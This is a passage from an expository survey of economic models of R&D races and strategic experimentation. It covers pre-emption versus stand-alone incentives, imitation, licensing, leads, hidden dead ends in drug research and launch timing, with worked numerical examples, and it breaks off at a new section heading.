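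Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, separate two reasons to innovate. The stand-alone incentive is what a firm gains from innovating if its rival never will. The pre-emption incentive is the firm's payoff from being the innovator minus its payoff if the rival is, which here is V − ℓ.

The gain from winning now is a weighted average of (rV + c(x))/(r + x), with weight r + x, and V − ℓ, with weight y. The first term is the gain for a firm that searches alone at rate x, and the second is the pre-emption incentive. In the example, a lone firm gains 0.358 from winning now. The pre-emption incentive is 1 when the loser gets nothing, so a rival makes the firm search harder, and it is zero when the loser gets 1, so a rival makes the firm search less. The two incentives are equal at ℓ = 0.642, where a rival has no effect.

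The distinction also helps with an old dispute, which *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) reviews. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate because they hope for temporary monopoly profits. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that an existing monopolist has a weak reason to innovate, because profits from the new product partly replace those it already earns. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist may still innovate to keep a competitor out.

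Suppose an established firm's business is worth 0.8. It would be worth 1 if the firm innovated and 0.2 if a newcomer did. The firm's stand-alone incentive is 0.2, as Arrow's argument suggests, but its pre-emption incentive is 0.8. The firm may have little interest in the innovation until a newcomer starts working on it.

### How imitation and licensing turn a race into a waiting game

Patents are often weak, and if competitors can imitate a discovery cheaply, ℓ rises towards V and each firm becomes more willing to let the other pay for the research. Reinganum finds that a higher payoff for the imitator makes every firm search more slowly at every date before the final one.

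Firms keep searching even if imitation costs nothing and the imitator earns as much as the innovator. Reinganum notes that if research led to a discovery on a known date, each firm would wait for the other and no equilibrium would exist. When success is uncertain, the rival may not succeed for a long time, so it's worth searching a little. In the example with ℓ = 1, each firm searches at 0.227.

But rivals who can copy also compete in the new market afterwards, which lowers V as well as raising ℓ. In one of Reinganum's examples, all n firms sell the new product, and each earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent holder would earn alone. With two firms, V and ℓ are both 4/9. Each firm in the race above would then search at 0.142, which is less than a lone firm would, and the discovery would take 3.5 years on average instead of the lone firm's 2.8. With three firms, it would take 4.1 years.

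Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, study a newcomer that can license its invention to an established firm instead of competing with it. Both gain from such a deal because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms do together. Licensing can speed up or slow down research, depending on how the firms split that gain.

Suppose a licence adds 0.2 to the firms' combined earnings in the example with V = 1 and ℓ = 0. If the winner keeps the whole gain, each firm searches at a rate of 0.830, compared with 0.696 without licensing. If they share it equally, the rate is 0.704, and if the loser gets it all, it is 0.581. Licensing therefore slows the search only when the loser has a strong bargaining position. Gans and Stern add that when patents are weak, an established firm may do research to bargain better with a successful newcomer, so licensing can also give the likely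 buyer a reason to search.

Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. A leader that can easily copy a major innovation may prefer to let a smaller firm pay to develop it.

A similar waiting problem arises when firms adopt a new technology instead of inventing one. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model by Marco Mariotti in which the first adopter reveals to everyone how good the technology is. Each firm wants another to go first, although waiting postpones the profits. In the equilibrium he studies, with positive probability no firm ever adopts the technology. In practice, no major American steelmaker adopted the basic oxygen furnace until 1964, although this major advance dates from 1949. The firms may have been waiting for each other, but they may also have been waiting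 for the furnace to improve or become cheaper.

Imitation doesn't always discourage research, either. The argument above assumes a single discovery and that copying only divides its value. Bessen and Maskin, in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, show that an inventor can make more profit when others imitate if inventions build on one another and firms pursue different lines of research. Katz and Ordover (1990) point out that knowledge leaking from other firms can raise a firm's research spending if it makes the firm's own research more productive.

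### Copying and exclusion between strict rivals

The firms in these races care only about their own earnings, while strict rivals care about the margin between them, so each also benefits from the other's research costs. Two equal rivals each expect a margin of zero, so being in the race is worth zero to each. Winning creates a margin of V − ℓ, which is therefore the whole gain from winning now. If searching at rate x costs x²/2, strict rivals each search at rate V − ℓ.

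| Loser's own payoff, ℓ | Self-interested firms | Strict rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.696 | 1.000 |
| 0.642 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| 0.9 | 0.258 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0 |

A lone firm searches at 0.358, so strict rivalry speeds up the search when ℓ is below 0.642 and slows it down when ℓ is above that. The turning point is the same as for self-interested firms, but strict rivals react more strongly on both sides. Strict rivals don't search at all if the loser can use the discovery immediately and at no cost.

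The zero-sum bandit is close to the bottom of this table. Bob can follow Alice onto a good arm one round later, so at β = 0.9 her lead is only a tenth of the discovery's value.

An exclusive right would reverse the result. Take a uniform prior, β = 0.9 and p = 0.6, and suppose that the first player to succeed on the risky arm gains the exclusive right to use it, with a coin toss to settle ties. If Alice explores alone, she expects to earn 0.1 less than Bob in the first round. If her pull fails, Bob can tell because she hasn't gained the exclusive right, so they are level from then on. If it succeeds, she expects 2/3 per round while Bob gets 0.6. After discounting, the later rounds are worth nine full rounds, so this advantage is worth 0.6. Her chance of success is one half, so her expected lead is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. When Bob can copy her, the same plan leaves her 0.07 behind.

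In Katz and Shapiro's terms, Alice has a positive stand-alone incentive whether or not Bob can copy her, since she would gain 0.2 by exploring if he didn't exist. Her pre-emption incentive is negative when he can copy, because she would rather be the copier than the explorer, but exclusion makes it positive.

The exclusive right also raises the value of p at which the rivals stop exploring to the Gittins index, 0.703, from somewhere between 0.552 and 0.580 when they can copy each other. For p above one half, a lone player gives up on the risky arm if the first pull fails. Alice and Bob are level again after that same failure, so Alice's expected lead from exploring alone equals a lone player's expected gain from exploring. That lead is positive for p below 0.703, and both rivals explore in the first round.

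## Who wins when one player starts ahead?

The rivals in the races above start as equals. In practice, one firm may start earlier, know more, have a more profitable existing business or serve more customers. Such an advantage can decide the contest at the outset, but it can also make the leading firm search less or lose more often.

### When a day's lead is enough

Fudenberg and colleagues study races in which past research helps, so a firm can pull ahead. Suppose a firm's discovery rate starts at zero and rises by 0.0314 for each year it spends on the project. Research costs 1 per year, the winner gets V = 8, the loser gets ℓ = 0, and there is no discounting. A lone firm then needs 7.07 years on average to make the discovery and earns 0.93 on average. If two firms start together and never stop, the discovery takes 5 years on average, so each pays an average of 5 for an even chance of 8 and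 loses 1 on average.

Suppose Alice's company starts one day before Bob's. If both continued, Bob's company would have an almost even chance of making the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in the only perfect equilibrium, Bob's company still gives up immediately.

The proof works backwards. The early years are the least productive, so a firm that has completed them has less reason to quit. With about 1.2 years of experience each, both companies would just break even by racing to the end. Alice's company reaches that point slightly earlier. From then on it will certainly stay, and Bob's company, still just short of breaking even, will quit. Before then, Bob's company would spend far more than its small chance of a discovery is worth, so it does better not to start.

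If Bob's company could commit to finishing whatever happened, Alice's would do better to leave. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such promises because Bob's company would not want to keep them. Their result depends on the trailing company being unable to "leapfrog" the leader. Here both companies work at the same fixed pace, so the one-day gap never closes. Bob's company could still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite. A small lead is just as decisive when firms can vary their pace, provided the leader sees at once what its rival is doing.

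### Overtaking by luck

Leapfrogging becomes possible when the project has two stages. Suppose V = 12, and each stage has a constant discovery rate of 0.2 per year and costs 1 per year. On average, a lone firm takes ten years and earns 2. If two firms raced and neither ever quit, each would lose 0.25 on average.

Once one firm completes the first stage, the other would expect to lose 0.75 by continuing, so it quits. The remaining firm has a project worth 7. At the start, each firm has an even chance of winning the 7 and pays for 2.5 years of research on average, so its expected profit is 1 and both enter. A day's head start gives no advantage here because a day of unsuccessful research doesn't raise the chance of success on the next day. Fudenberg and colleagues find that if experience does raise the discovery rate in the first stage, the late firm may leave at once or stay for a while in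 the hope of an early discovery.

In the 1985 race of Harris and Vickers, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition is confined to the first stage. Who wins depends, among other things, on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, note that rivals in this model quit as soon as one firm is ahead, and that this result disappears when the duration of each step is uncertain. Harris and Vickers made the duration uncertain in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows.

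The earlier race with V = 1, ℓ = 0, r = 0.1 and a search cost of x²/2 shows the same pattern if a firm needs two successes to win:

| Position | Search rate | Value of the firm's place |
|---|---|---|
| both need two successes | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| leader needs one, follower two: leader | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| leader needs one, follower two: follower | 0.249 | 0.055 |
| both need one success | 0.696 | 0.304 |

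The follower still wins about 17% of the time. It never quits, because searching very slowly costs almost nothing in this model. In the examples above from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must either pay the full running cost or leave, so a follower that expects a loss quits instead of slowing down.

### Overtaking in secret

A firm that is behind can also catch up if the leader doesn't see its effort in time. Fudenberg and colleagues model this as a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step or take two, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If both firms finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has gone further, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

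Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. Alice's company needs one more step and Bob's needs two. If Bob's company were certain to give up, Alice's company would take a single step. Bob's company could then take two steps, paying 3 for an even chance of winning 20. If Alice's company always took two steps, Bob's company would give up, and Alice's would have spent 2 more than it needed to. Neither company can be predictable, so both randomise.

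Alice's company takes the single step with probability 0.3. An attempt to catch up then brings Bob's company 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, exactly what it costs. Bob's company makes the attempt with probability 0.2. Alice's then expects 17 from either choice, since 20 − 3 = 17 and 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 9 = 17. Bob's company wins the patent 3% of the time and expects to earn nothing. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the finish, gives the other positions:

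| Steps left for the leader | Chance that a firm one step behind tries to catch up | Each firm's profit if they are level instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

A firm two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then advances one step at a time. With six steps left, the leader earns 14. If two firms are instead level with six steps left, both take two steps every period, and each spends 9 for half of the 20 prize.

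Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a larger prize makes both firms try harder when one is a step behind, but their formulas support this only for the leader. If the patent is worth 30 instead of 20, the chance that Bob's company tries to catch up from one step behind at the end falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Alice's company now loses more if it is caught, so a smaller risk of being caught is enough to make it hurry. A larger prize does lengthen the part of the race in which a follower may still try.

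The follower's chance of winning depends on how long its effort stays hidden. If firms learn of each other's effort twice as often and can take only half as many steps in between, a follower competes only when it is half a step behind. As the time between observations shrinks to zero, any lead ends the race.

Hopenhayn and Squintani find a related effect of secrecy on when firms patent. Each firm's invention improves at random times. If rivals can see the improvements, each firm fears that the other will file first, so it files for ever smaller inventions. If the improvements are secret, a firm doesn't know how close its rival is to filing, so both wait longer.

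### A better fallback

A better safe arm can reduce a player's interest in competing for the risky one. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) give one player in the drilling problem of Keller and colleagues a better safe arm. Suppose Bob's old site pays 1 per year, Alice's pays 1.2 and a good new site pays 2, with the same strike rate (0.2) and interest rate (0.1) as before. Alone, Bob would drill the new site until his belief that it is good fell to 0.25. Alice would stop at 0.33, because she gives up more income by drilling and gains less from a strike.

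Their strategies differ more when they play together. Bob still drills until the belief falls to 0.25, but Alice can now watch him without drilling herself, and she joins in only when the belief is above 0.494. If they start at a belief of 0.6 and the site is good, Bob strikes oil first with probability 0.60 and Alice with probability 0.17. Otherwise, both give up before either finds oil.

Equal companies cannot both use a cut-off, because the one that stops first would also be the first to want to drill again at higher beliefs. A higher safe payoff makes Alice both the first to stop and more reluctant to join. Das and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with two cut-offs exists if and only if her safe payoff exceeds Bob's by enough. In the example, Alice's old site must pay at least 7% more than Bob's. If it pays only 5% more, Alice wants to drill at any belief above 0.429, but Bob joins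 her only above 0.439. Between those beliefs he would let her drill alone, even though he drills alone at lower ones.

The paper offers this as one reason why innovations often come from startups. But Alice doesn't lose from Bob's drilling. At a belief of 0.494, she expects 0.21 per year more than her old site pays, while Bob expects only 0.19 more than his. Neither player can keep the other off a good site, so there is no prize for finding one first.

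The companion paper, *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019), gives the players equal fallbacks but different technologies for exploring. In its model, there is always an equilibrium in which the player with the worse technology uses a cut-off. All equilibria in which choices depend only on the shared belief involve the same total amount of exploration, but the players reach an answer sooner in some than in others.

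### When the better-informed firm wins less often

Awaya and Krishna (2021), in *Startups and Upstarts*, study a race between an established firm and a startup to complete a project that may be impossible. The firms differ only in what they know. Each starts with a private hint, good or bad, about whether the project is possible, and the established firm's hint is more reliable. A firm that quits cannot return, and its rival sees it quit.

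Suppose the project is feasible with probability 0.5, and the established firm's hint is right 90% of the time and the startup's 70%. Research costs 1 per year, the patent is worth 16, and if the project is feasible, each active firm succeeds at a rate of 0.5 per year. Research pays for itself as long as the firm puts the probability that the project is feasible above 0.125.

| Established firm's hint | Startup's hint | Probability | Belief given both hints | What happens if nobody succeeds |
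|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.33 | 0.955 | both search for 5.0 years |
| good | bad | 0.17 | 0.794 | both search for 3.3 years |
| bad | good | 0.17 | 0.206 | the startup searches alone for 1.2 years |
| bad | bad | 0.33 | 0.045 | both stay out |

The firms have equal chances except when the established firm's hint is bad and the startup's is good. The startup therefore wins 23.7% of the time and the established firm 22.1%. If each firm had no rival, the established firm would succeed more often, 44.3% of the time against 42.9%.

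After a bad hint, the established firm's belief is 0.10, too low to start. Entering just to learn the startup's hint would not help, because the startup would take the entry as a sign of a good hint and stay for 3.3 years even if its own hint were bad. Even a good startup hint would justify only 0.6 years of joint search, so the established firm would learn the hint too late to use it. The startup, by contrast, learns the established firm's hint immediately, by seeing whether it enters.

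Awaya and Krishna show that the startup does strictly better when its good hint outweighs the established firm's bad hint by enough to make research worthwhile. In the example, the startup's hint must be right more than 56% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the established firm's hint must be right less than 94% of the time, because a nearly certain bad hint would stop the startup too. This is the only equilibrium when the established firm's information is much better, but there is also one with the roles reversed when the two firms' information is similarly good.

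The established firm's payoff rises with the accuracy of its hint, so it would not gain by replacing experienced researchers with novices. Moving second does not explain why the startup wins, since the order in which the firms leave depends on their hints. To isolate the cause, Awaya and Krishna let firms hide their exits. Neither firm can then learn from the other, and the better-informed firm earns more.

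How much this matters in practice is harder to judge. Awaya and Krishna cite a history of the hard-disk industry in which only IBM's disk-drive business, out of 17 in 1976, survived until 1995. But they also cite a 2017 study by Igami, which attributes about 60% of the turnover in one later generation of drives to Arrow's explanation, that a new product partly replaces profits the established firm already earns. So the success of startups is not in itself evidence for the information effect.

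### Competing for users and their data

In all these models, a firm can keep researching as long as it pays for the research. A search engine or a recommendation service also needs users to learn from. In *Competing bandits*, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) model two firms that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time, each picks a firm, and only that firm sees the result. The firms choose their learning algorithms in advance to attract as many users as possible.

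Suppose users know both firms' algorithms and always pick the firm with the higher expected reward. Each firm then does best by always offering the option that currently looks best, as strict rivals do when both see every result. It does so here because a firm that explores offers its next user slightly less on average. That user goes to the rival, and so does every later one, because the exploring firm gets no new data to improve with. If users always break ties in favour of one firm, that firm can win them all without learning anything.

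The result changes if some users choose at random. A much better learning algorithm then eventually attracts all the other users, because it receives enough data to improve. But Mansour and colleagues show that a firm can beat any exploring algorithm by using a copy of it that sometimes makes the greedy choice, so the best learner is not guaranteed to win.

In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) add simulations in which users judge a firm by the average of its last 100 rewards. Each firm chooses among ten options that either succeed or fail. Each firm first serves some users without competition, and then 2,000 users arrive while the firms compete. The simulations repeat every contest on 1,000 randomly drawn sets of success probabilities. The table shows the share of users won by Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores less as it learns more, against a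 greedy rival.

| Success probabilities of the ten options | 20 free users each | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| one at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With only 20 free users, exploration loses in the first two rows because its early mistakes drive users away before its better learning can help. In half of the first row's contests, every user chose the same firm from the start. In the third row, no option is very bad, so exploring does little harm.

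A head start changes which algorithm a firm should choose. In the setting of the first row, a firm that has 200 extra users to itself does best with Thompson sampling, whatever the entrant does, because it can explore while users have nowhere else to go. The entrant does best with the greedy algorithm but gets only 12% of the users who arrive after it enters, compared with the 30% it would get against a greedy incumbent.

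The head start gives the incumbent both data and a reputation. When Aridor and colleagues let the incumbent keep only the data, the greedy entrant got 15% of users. When they let it keep only the reputation, the entrant got 34%. Data therefore accounts for most of the advantage of an incumbent that explores well. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), an earlier version of this work, concludes that even a small data advantage leads to substantial long-term market power. Users still do better in these simulations when one firm has a head start than when both enter together, because the incumbent learns more.

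Random users can also help the better learner recover, but slowly. If a tenth of users choose at random and each firm has 20 free users, Thompson sampling wins 43% of the first 2,000 users in the setting of the first row, and its share reaches 76% after 10,000. Without random users it stays near 30%. The firms in these models cannot lower their prices, though lower prices might let them compensate early users for exploration. Unlike Bob in the zero-sum bandit, they also cannot copy each other's discoveries, so the follower cannot learn from the leader's data.

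The models locate the lead in different places, and that determines what the player behind can do:

| Model | What the lead consists of | What the player behind can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, single stage | experience | nothing, so it quits |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, hidden steps | progress | try to catch up unseen, if one step behind |
| Das and colleagues | a better fallback | explore longer and often succeed first |
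| Awaya and Krishna | knowledge | learn it from whether the leader stays |
| Aridor and colleagues | data and reputation | avoid exploring and hope to keep some users |

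## What if nobody knows whether the prize exists?

In most of the patent races discussed so far, a firm that searches long enough will succeed, but success isn't guaranteed in many real projects. A drug company may spend years looking for a compound that blocks a harmful protein when no safe one exists. The race is then a bandit game in which research is the risky arm, and every failure makes the firms less willing to try again.

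Suppose a project is feasible with probability 0.5. A try succeeds with probability 0.3 if the project is feasible and never succeeds otherwise. A try therefore fails with probability 0.7 if the project is feasible and 1 if it is not. After one failure, the belief that the project is feasible falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or 0.41. If two firms each try once and both fail, the belief falls to 0.245/(0.245 + 0.5), or 0.33. A rival's failure lowers a firm's belief as much as its own does, if the firm can see it.

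### When both firms quit at the same moment

Suppose first that each firm can see whether the other is still searching. If the project is feasible, each active firm succeeds at rate α per year. Research costs c per year, the winner gets a prize V, and the loser gets nothing. The firms both assign probability b to the project being feasible.

Staying in the race brings a firm αbV per year on average and costs c. The belief falls as long as nobody succeeds, so once research stops paying, it will not start paying again. The firm therefore quits when αbV = c, at the belief

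b = c/(αV)

A lone firm quits at the same belief as a firm with a rival. The rival may win and end the firm's chances, but those chances are worth nothing by the time the firm would quit. The rival's success would also prove the project feasible, but too late for the firm to profit. Jaske (2023), in *Dynamic Models of Innovation and Learning*, derives the same cut-off and credits Choi's 1991 model as the first of this kind.

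In the earlier example of a startup racing an established firm, where c = 1, V = 16 and α = 0.5, this cut-off is 0.125. Starting from a belief of 0.5, a lone firm reaches it after 3.9 years of failure, and two firms reach it after just under two. Either way, the probability of abandoning a feasible project is 1/7.

A single owner of both firms would keep both laboratories running until the belief that the prize exists fell to the same level at which the rivals quit, so by that benchmark rivalry produces the right amount of research. The firms don't free-ride, because the patent makes a rival's discovery useless to the loser. They don't overspend as in the earlier races, because each works at one fixed pace and cannot buy extra speed at a rising cost.

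*Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms choosing between a traditional method and an innovative one of uncertain quality. The rivals behave as a joint owner, or cartel, would if and only if they are equally able to exploit a good innovative method.

It also matters that the firms can choose only whether to stay. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), each firm chooses a probability distribution over when its breakthrough happens, including the possibility that it never does. The winner values the whole prize, but a planner values only the time saved. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a firm succeeds in year 2, when its rival would have succeeded in year 3. In present value, the firm collects 0.82 of the prize, but its work adds only 0.08. If the rival would never have succeeded, the firm's work adds the full 0.82, so the gap between what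 the firm collects and what it adds shrinks as the rival becomes more likely to fail.

Jaske also lets research draw resources away from a firm's existing business. If two firms sell identical products and compete on price, neither makes a profit when both do research or when neither does. But if only one stops, it can undercut its rival, whose resources are tied up in research. This competition effect gives each firm a reason to leave the race first. A racing effect works against this, since a firm that leaves may lose its customers if the rival succeeds. The firms quit together, as in the simple race, when the racing effect is stronger, and one after the other when the competition effect is stronger. In a market with linear demand where firms choose quantities, Jaske finds that total research is below the social optimum on average, although the firms may research side by side for too long.

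### Dead ends that nobody reports

Drug companies test between 5,000 and 10,000 compounds to find about 250 worth testing on animals, and about five of those reach trials on people. The rest stay in the company's private records, so a competitor about to test one of the same compounds cannot see them.

Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, model two companies that both start on a risky project and can switch to a safe one. In their numerical example, based on drug-industry reports, the weak company has a 2.6% chance of getting an answer each month and the strong one has a 6.5% chance. The risky project's answer is a drug worth $1.4 billion with probability 1/6, and otherwise a dead end worth nothing. The safe project's answer, such as an improvement to an existing drug, is always a product worth $87 million. Research costs $63 million per answer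 on average. Each company can see the other's patents but not its dead ends or choice of project, and neither can return to a project it has left.

The risky project is worth $233 million per answer on average, far more than the safe one. If the companies shared everything, both would work on the risky project until one of them had an answer, and then both would move to the safe one.

Each company hides a dead end to keep its rival away from the safe project. Suppose the weak company hits a dead end and quietly switches to the safe project, which it then has to itself until the strong company discovers the same dead end. In Akcigit and Liu's formulas, that position is worth $11.1 million. If the weak company announced its failure, the strong one would switch at once, and the weak company's position would be worth $6.6 million. The strong company also does better to keep quiet, though it would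 lose less by announcing a failure.

If nobody knows whether the risky project contains a drug, the weak company grows more pessimistic the longer the strong company announces nothing, because the strong company would have patented any drug it found and may instead have hit a dead end. The weak company learns nothing from its own lack of results, because in this model drugs and dead ends take equally long to find. The probability it assigns to the risky project containing a drug falls from 0.167 at the start to 0.056 after 36 months. A result from the risky project would then bring $79 million on average from a possible patent, and about $8 million more from the chance to work on the safe project afterwards. The total of $87 million equals what a result from the safe project brings, so the weak company switches to the safe project.

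The weak company switches to the safe project even if nobody has found a dead end, which Akcigit and Liu call a flight to safety. The strong company stays because it learns less from a slow rival's lack of news. After 36 months, its belief that the prize exists is 0.094, which still makes a risky answer worth $131 million.

Compared with full sharing, the companies therefore do too much research on dead ends and too little on projects that might still work. In 500,000 simulated races, they spent 14.9 firm-years and $499 million per new risky drug, against 11 firm-years and $382 million with full sharing. The companies lose 12–13% of their joint value, nearly all of it because of repeated dead ends. This figure leaves out the harm to patients, who would suffer most if companies abandoned a promising cure. The published version, *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, attributes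 the early switch to an information externality.

Akcigit and Liu suggest that hidden duplication may help explain why drug approvals per dollar of research fell by more than 90% between the early 1960s and the early 2000s. But companies may also have developed the easier drugs first, which would produce the same decline.

The loss stays at about $19 million even if the safe project earns only $1 more than it costs, because that dollar is enough to make each company keep quiet. But a tiny payment would then be enough to make it talk. Kenneth Arrow explained why companies may not arrange such payments themselves. A buyer has to see information to judge its value, and once it has seen the information, it has no reason to pay.

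Akcigit and Liu propose a mediator who holds a deposit from each company. The first to report a dead end, with data to prove it, receives the other's deposit, and both then move to the safe project. The payments must be large enough that a company reports immediately instead of keeping the safe project to itself for a while. Both companies must also want to join at the start, and neither may gain by leaving after it hits a dead end. If the safe project earns $10 million more than it costs, it is enough to pay $4.7 million to the weak company or $1.8 million to the strong one, whichever reports first, and the companies recover about $22 million. Most of the weak company's payment is meant to hurry the strong one, which has to pay it if the weak company reports first. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, because a real mediator would not know the details needed to set the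 right payments.

### A rival's exit comes as bad news

In Moscarini and Squintani's race, each firm's only private information is the hint it starts with. Each firm sees when the other leaves, and a firm that leaves cannot return.

An example that fits their formulas shows what can go wrong. Each firm has run a private pilot study until its first success and knows how long that took. Before the pilots, the firms knew as much as if they had seen one success in one year of research. The best estimate of the success rate is the total number of successes divided by the total years of research, counting that initial year, the pilots and both firms' time in the race. The prize is worth two years of research costs, so research is worthwhile while the estimated rate is above 0.5 per year. The initial success and the two pilots make three successes, so the firms should stop once the total reaches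 six years.

Suppose Alice's pilot took 1 year and Bob's took 1.2. With the original year, that makes 3.2 years in total. If the hints were public, the firms would split the remaining 2.8 years and both quit after 1.4 years.

With private hints, the firm with the less promising hint leaves first, so a firm whose rival is still in the race assumes that the rival's pilot went at least as well as its own. This makes both firms too optimistic, and Bob's firm stays for 1.64 years. When it quits, Alice can work out what its hint was. The years of trying now add up to 6.48, and the estimated rate is 0.46. Alice's firm had planned to stay until 1.78 years, but it leaves immediately and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

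The opposite mistake occurs when the hints are far apart. If Alice's pilot took 0.2 years and Bob's took 3, Bob's firm quits after 0.48 years, though it would have stayed until 0.9 had it known Alice's hint. Alice's firm continues alone for another 0.84 years. The firms do 1.8 firm-years of research in total, the same as with public hints, but take 1.32 years instead of 0.9.

In a 2007 version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani compare the race with a single team that shares its hints, discounting later research. Rivals do too much research when their hints are similar and too little when the hints differ widely. If the discount rate is high enough, delay matters more, and rivals do too little on average. Secrecy causes both problems, because firms with the same costs and public hints would do exactly what the team does.

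The survivor's curse also suggests a way to detect private information. Firms with different costs may quit at the same time if their hints are private, but almost never do if the hints are public. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which teams from Japan, the United States, Britain and the European programme ESPRIT tried to build massively parallel machines, and all gave up in the early 1990s. Their quitting around the same time is weak evidence of private information, because every team could see that the few machines they had built sold badly.

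### A first success that helps the rival

Many projects have an early success that proves the idea can work but doesn't yet earn a patent. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. Another group soon reached about 90 kelvin. After it presented its results at a conference in New York, hundreds of scientists joined the race.

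Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study two firms that need one success in research and another in development. Both firms see every result, and a firm that stops can start again later. The first research success encourages the other firm by proving the project feasible, but it also puts that firm at a disadvantage. Which effect is stronger depends on the value of the product.

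Suppose again that a try succeeds with probability 0.3 if the project is feasible. Each try costs 1, and the firms don't discount. When one firm has completed the research stage, the other follows only if the prize is at least 13.4.

| Prize | Firm behind after the first success | Leader's expected payoff | Rivals stop researching below a belief of | Joint owner stops below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
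| 13 | quits | 9.67 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 14 | follows | 8.35 | 0.399 | 0.313 |

The larger prize makes the leader worse off because it attracts a competitor. At a belief of 0.37, both firms would therefore research a product worth 13 but not one worth 14. Dosis and Muthoo describe the early stop for high-value products as free-riding, since the firm behind benefits from a success it didn't pay for. (Their Proposition 3 has this inequality the wrong way round, but the text after it is correct.)

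If the belief starts at 0.5, both firms try once. If both fail, the belief falls to 0.33 and they quit, whichever the prize. A joint owner would make the tries one at a time, up to two for the low-value product (a prize of 13) and up to three for the high-value product (a prize of 14). For the low-value product, the rivals give up at the right belief but may waste a try, because a single try might have succeeded. For the high-value product, they give up too soon, and if one succeeds, both pay for development when one would be enough.

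The waste from working side by side depends partly on the assumption that nobody discounts. An impatient owner might also run both laboratories to get the product sooner. Dosis and Muthoo report that their other results hold with discounting.

### Launching before the evidence is in

A firm may also have a project it could launch now and only need to decide how long to keep testing it. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models this case with tests that can reveal that a project is bad but never prove that it is good. Each month without a failure makes a firm more confident, whereas in the races above firms grew less confident as time passed. The first firm to launch collects all the revenue if the project is good, and a firm whose launch fails loses the cost of launching.

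In one of their examples, the project is good with probability 0.5, the launch cost is 0.7 and revenue is 1. Each firm's tests expose a bad project at a rate of 0.8 per year. The table adds an interest rate of 10%, which affects only the lone firm's launch date.

| | First possible launch, in years | Belief that the project is good at launch | Chance that a bad project is launched |
|---|---|---|---|
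| lone firm | 3.81 | 0.95 | 5% |
| rivals, public failures | 0.53 | 0.70 | 43% |
| rivals, private failures | 1.06 | 0.70 | 43% |

The lone firm tests for almost four years and makes an expected profit of 0.09. With two rivals, a firm that waited that long would lose the race, so each tries to launch just before the other, until the expected profit falls to zero. Rivals test far too little compared with the lone firm.

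When failures are private, a firm whose rival hasn't launched yet must consider that the rival may have found a flaw and given up. Being first is then a bad sign, much like winning an auction because everyone else valued the item less. The firms wait longer to compensate, and they choose their launch dates at random. Neither firm gains from the delay, but a planner prefers later launches, and therefore private failures, if a failed launch harms the public more than the firm, as with an ineffective drug that a public insurer pays for. The opposite holds if a successful launch has large benefits for others.

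Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023) reach a more favourable view of openness in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*. In their model, two researchers run experiments that may yield a partial finding or a breakthrough, but nobody knows whether a breakthrough is possible. Whoever publishes first takes all the credit. Suppose a partial finding is worth 1, a breakthrough is worth 11, and each round of delay reduces these values by 5%. Two cooperating researchers continue as long as the chance of a breakthrough in the next round is above 0.5%. Two rivals who both have partial findings, and expect each other to publish in the next round, stop as soon as the chance falls below 11%. They stop earlier because publishing now secures the full value of 1, while waiting leaves only an even chance of getting the credit.

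Rival researchers experiment less than a cooperating pair, whether or not results are public. But public results can lengthen the search and raise the researchers' total payoff when a breakthrough is probably impossible, would be rare even if possible, and experiments often produce nothing. Sharing results lets the two researchers coordinate using what both have learned. This model has no winner's curse, because the important news is good and a researcher who has it publishes immediately.

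*Search Contests* (2026) also finds that rivals search less, but they learn nothing from each other because each player's discoveries are private and independent of the other's. Competition discourages search by reducing the value of the prize.

The benefit of paying firms to report failures they would otherwise hide depends on the setting. In Akcigit and Liu's race, it works because a reported dead end stops the rival from wasting money on it. In the launch game of Bobtcheff and colleagues, a payment raises the firms' earnings but does not make them test for longer, because the fear of being second still determines when they launch. The payments affect the launch only by making failures public, which brings it forward. Disclosure becomes more attractive when the firm that comes second also earns something, so Bobtcheff and colleagues would soften the winner-takes-all competition before regulating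 disclosure.

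## Can patents, royalties or shared prizes restore exploration?

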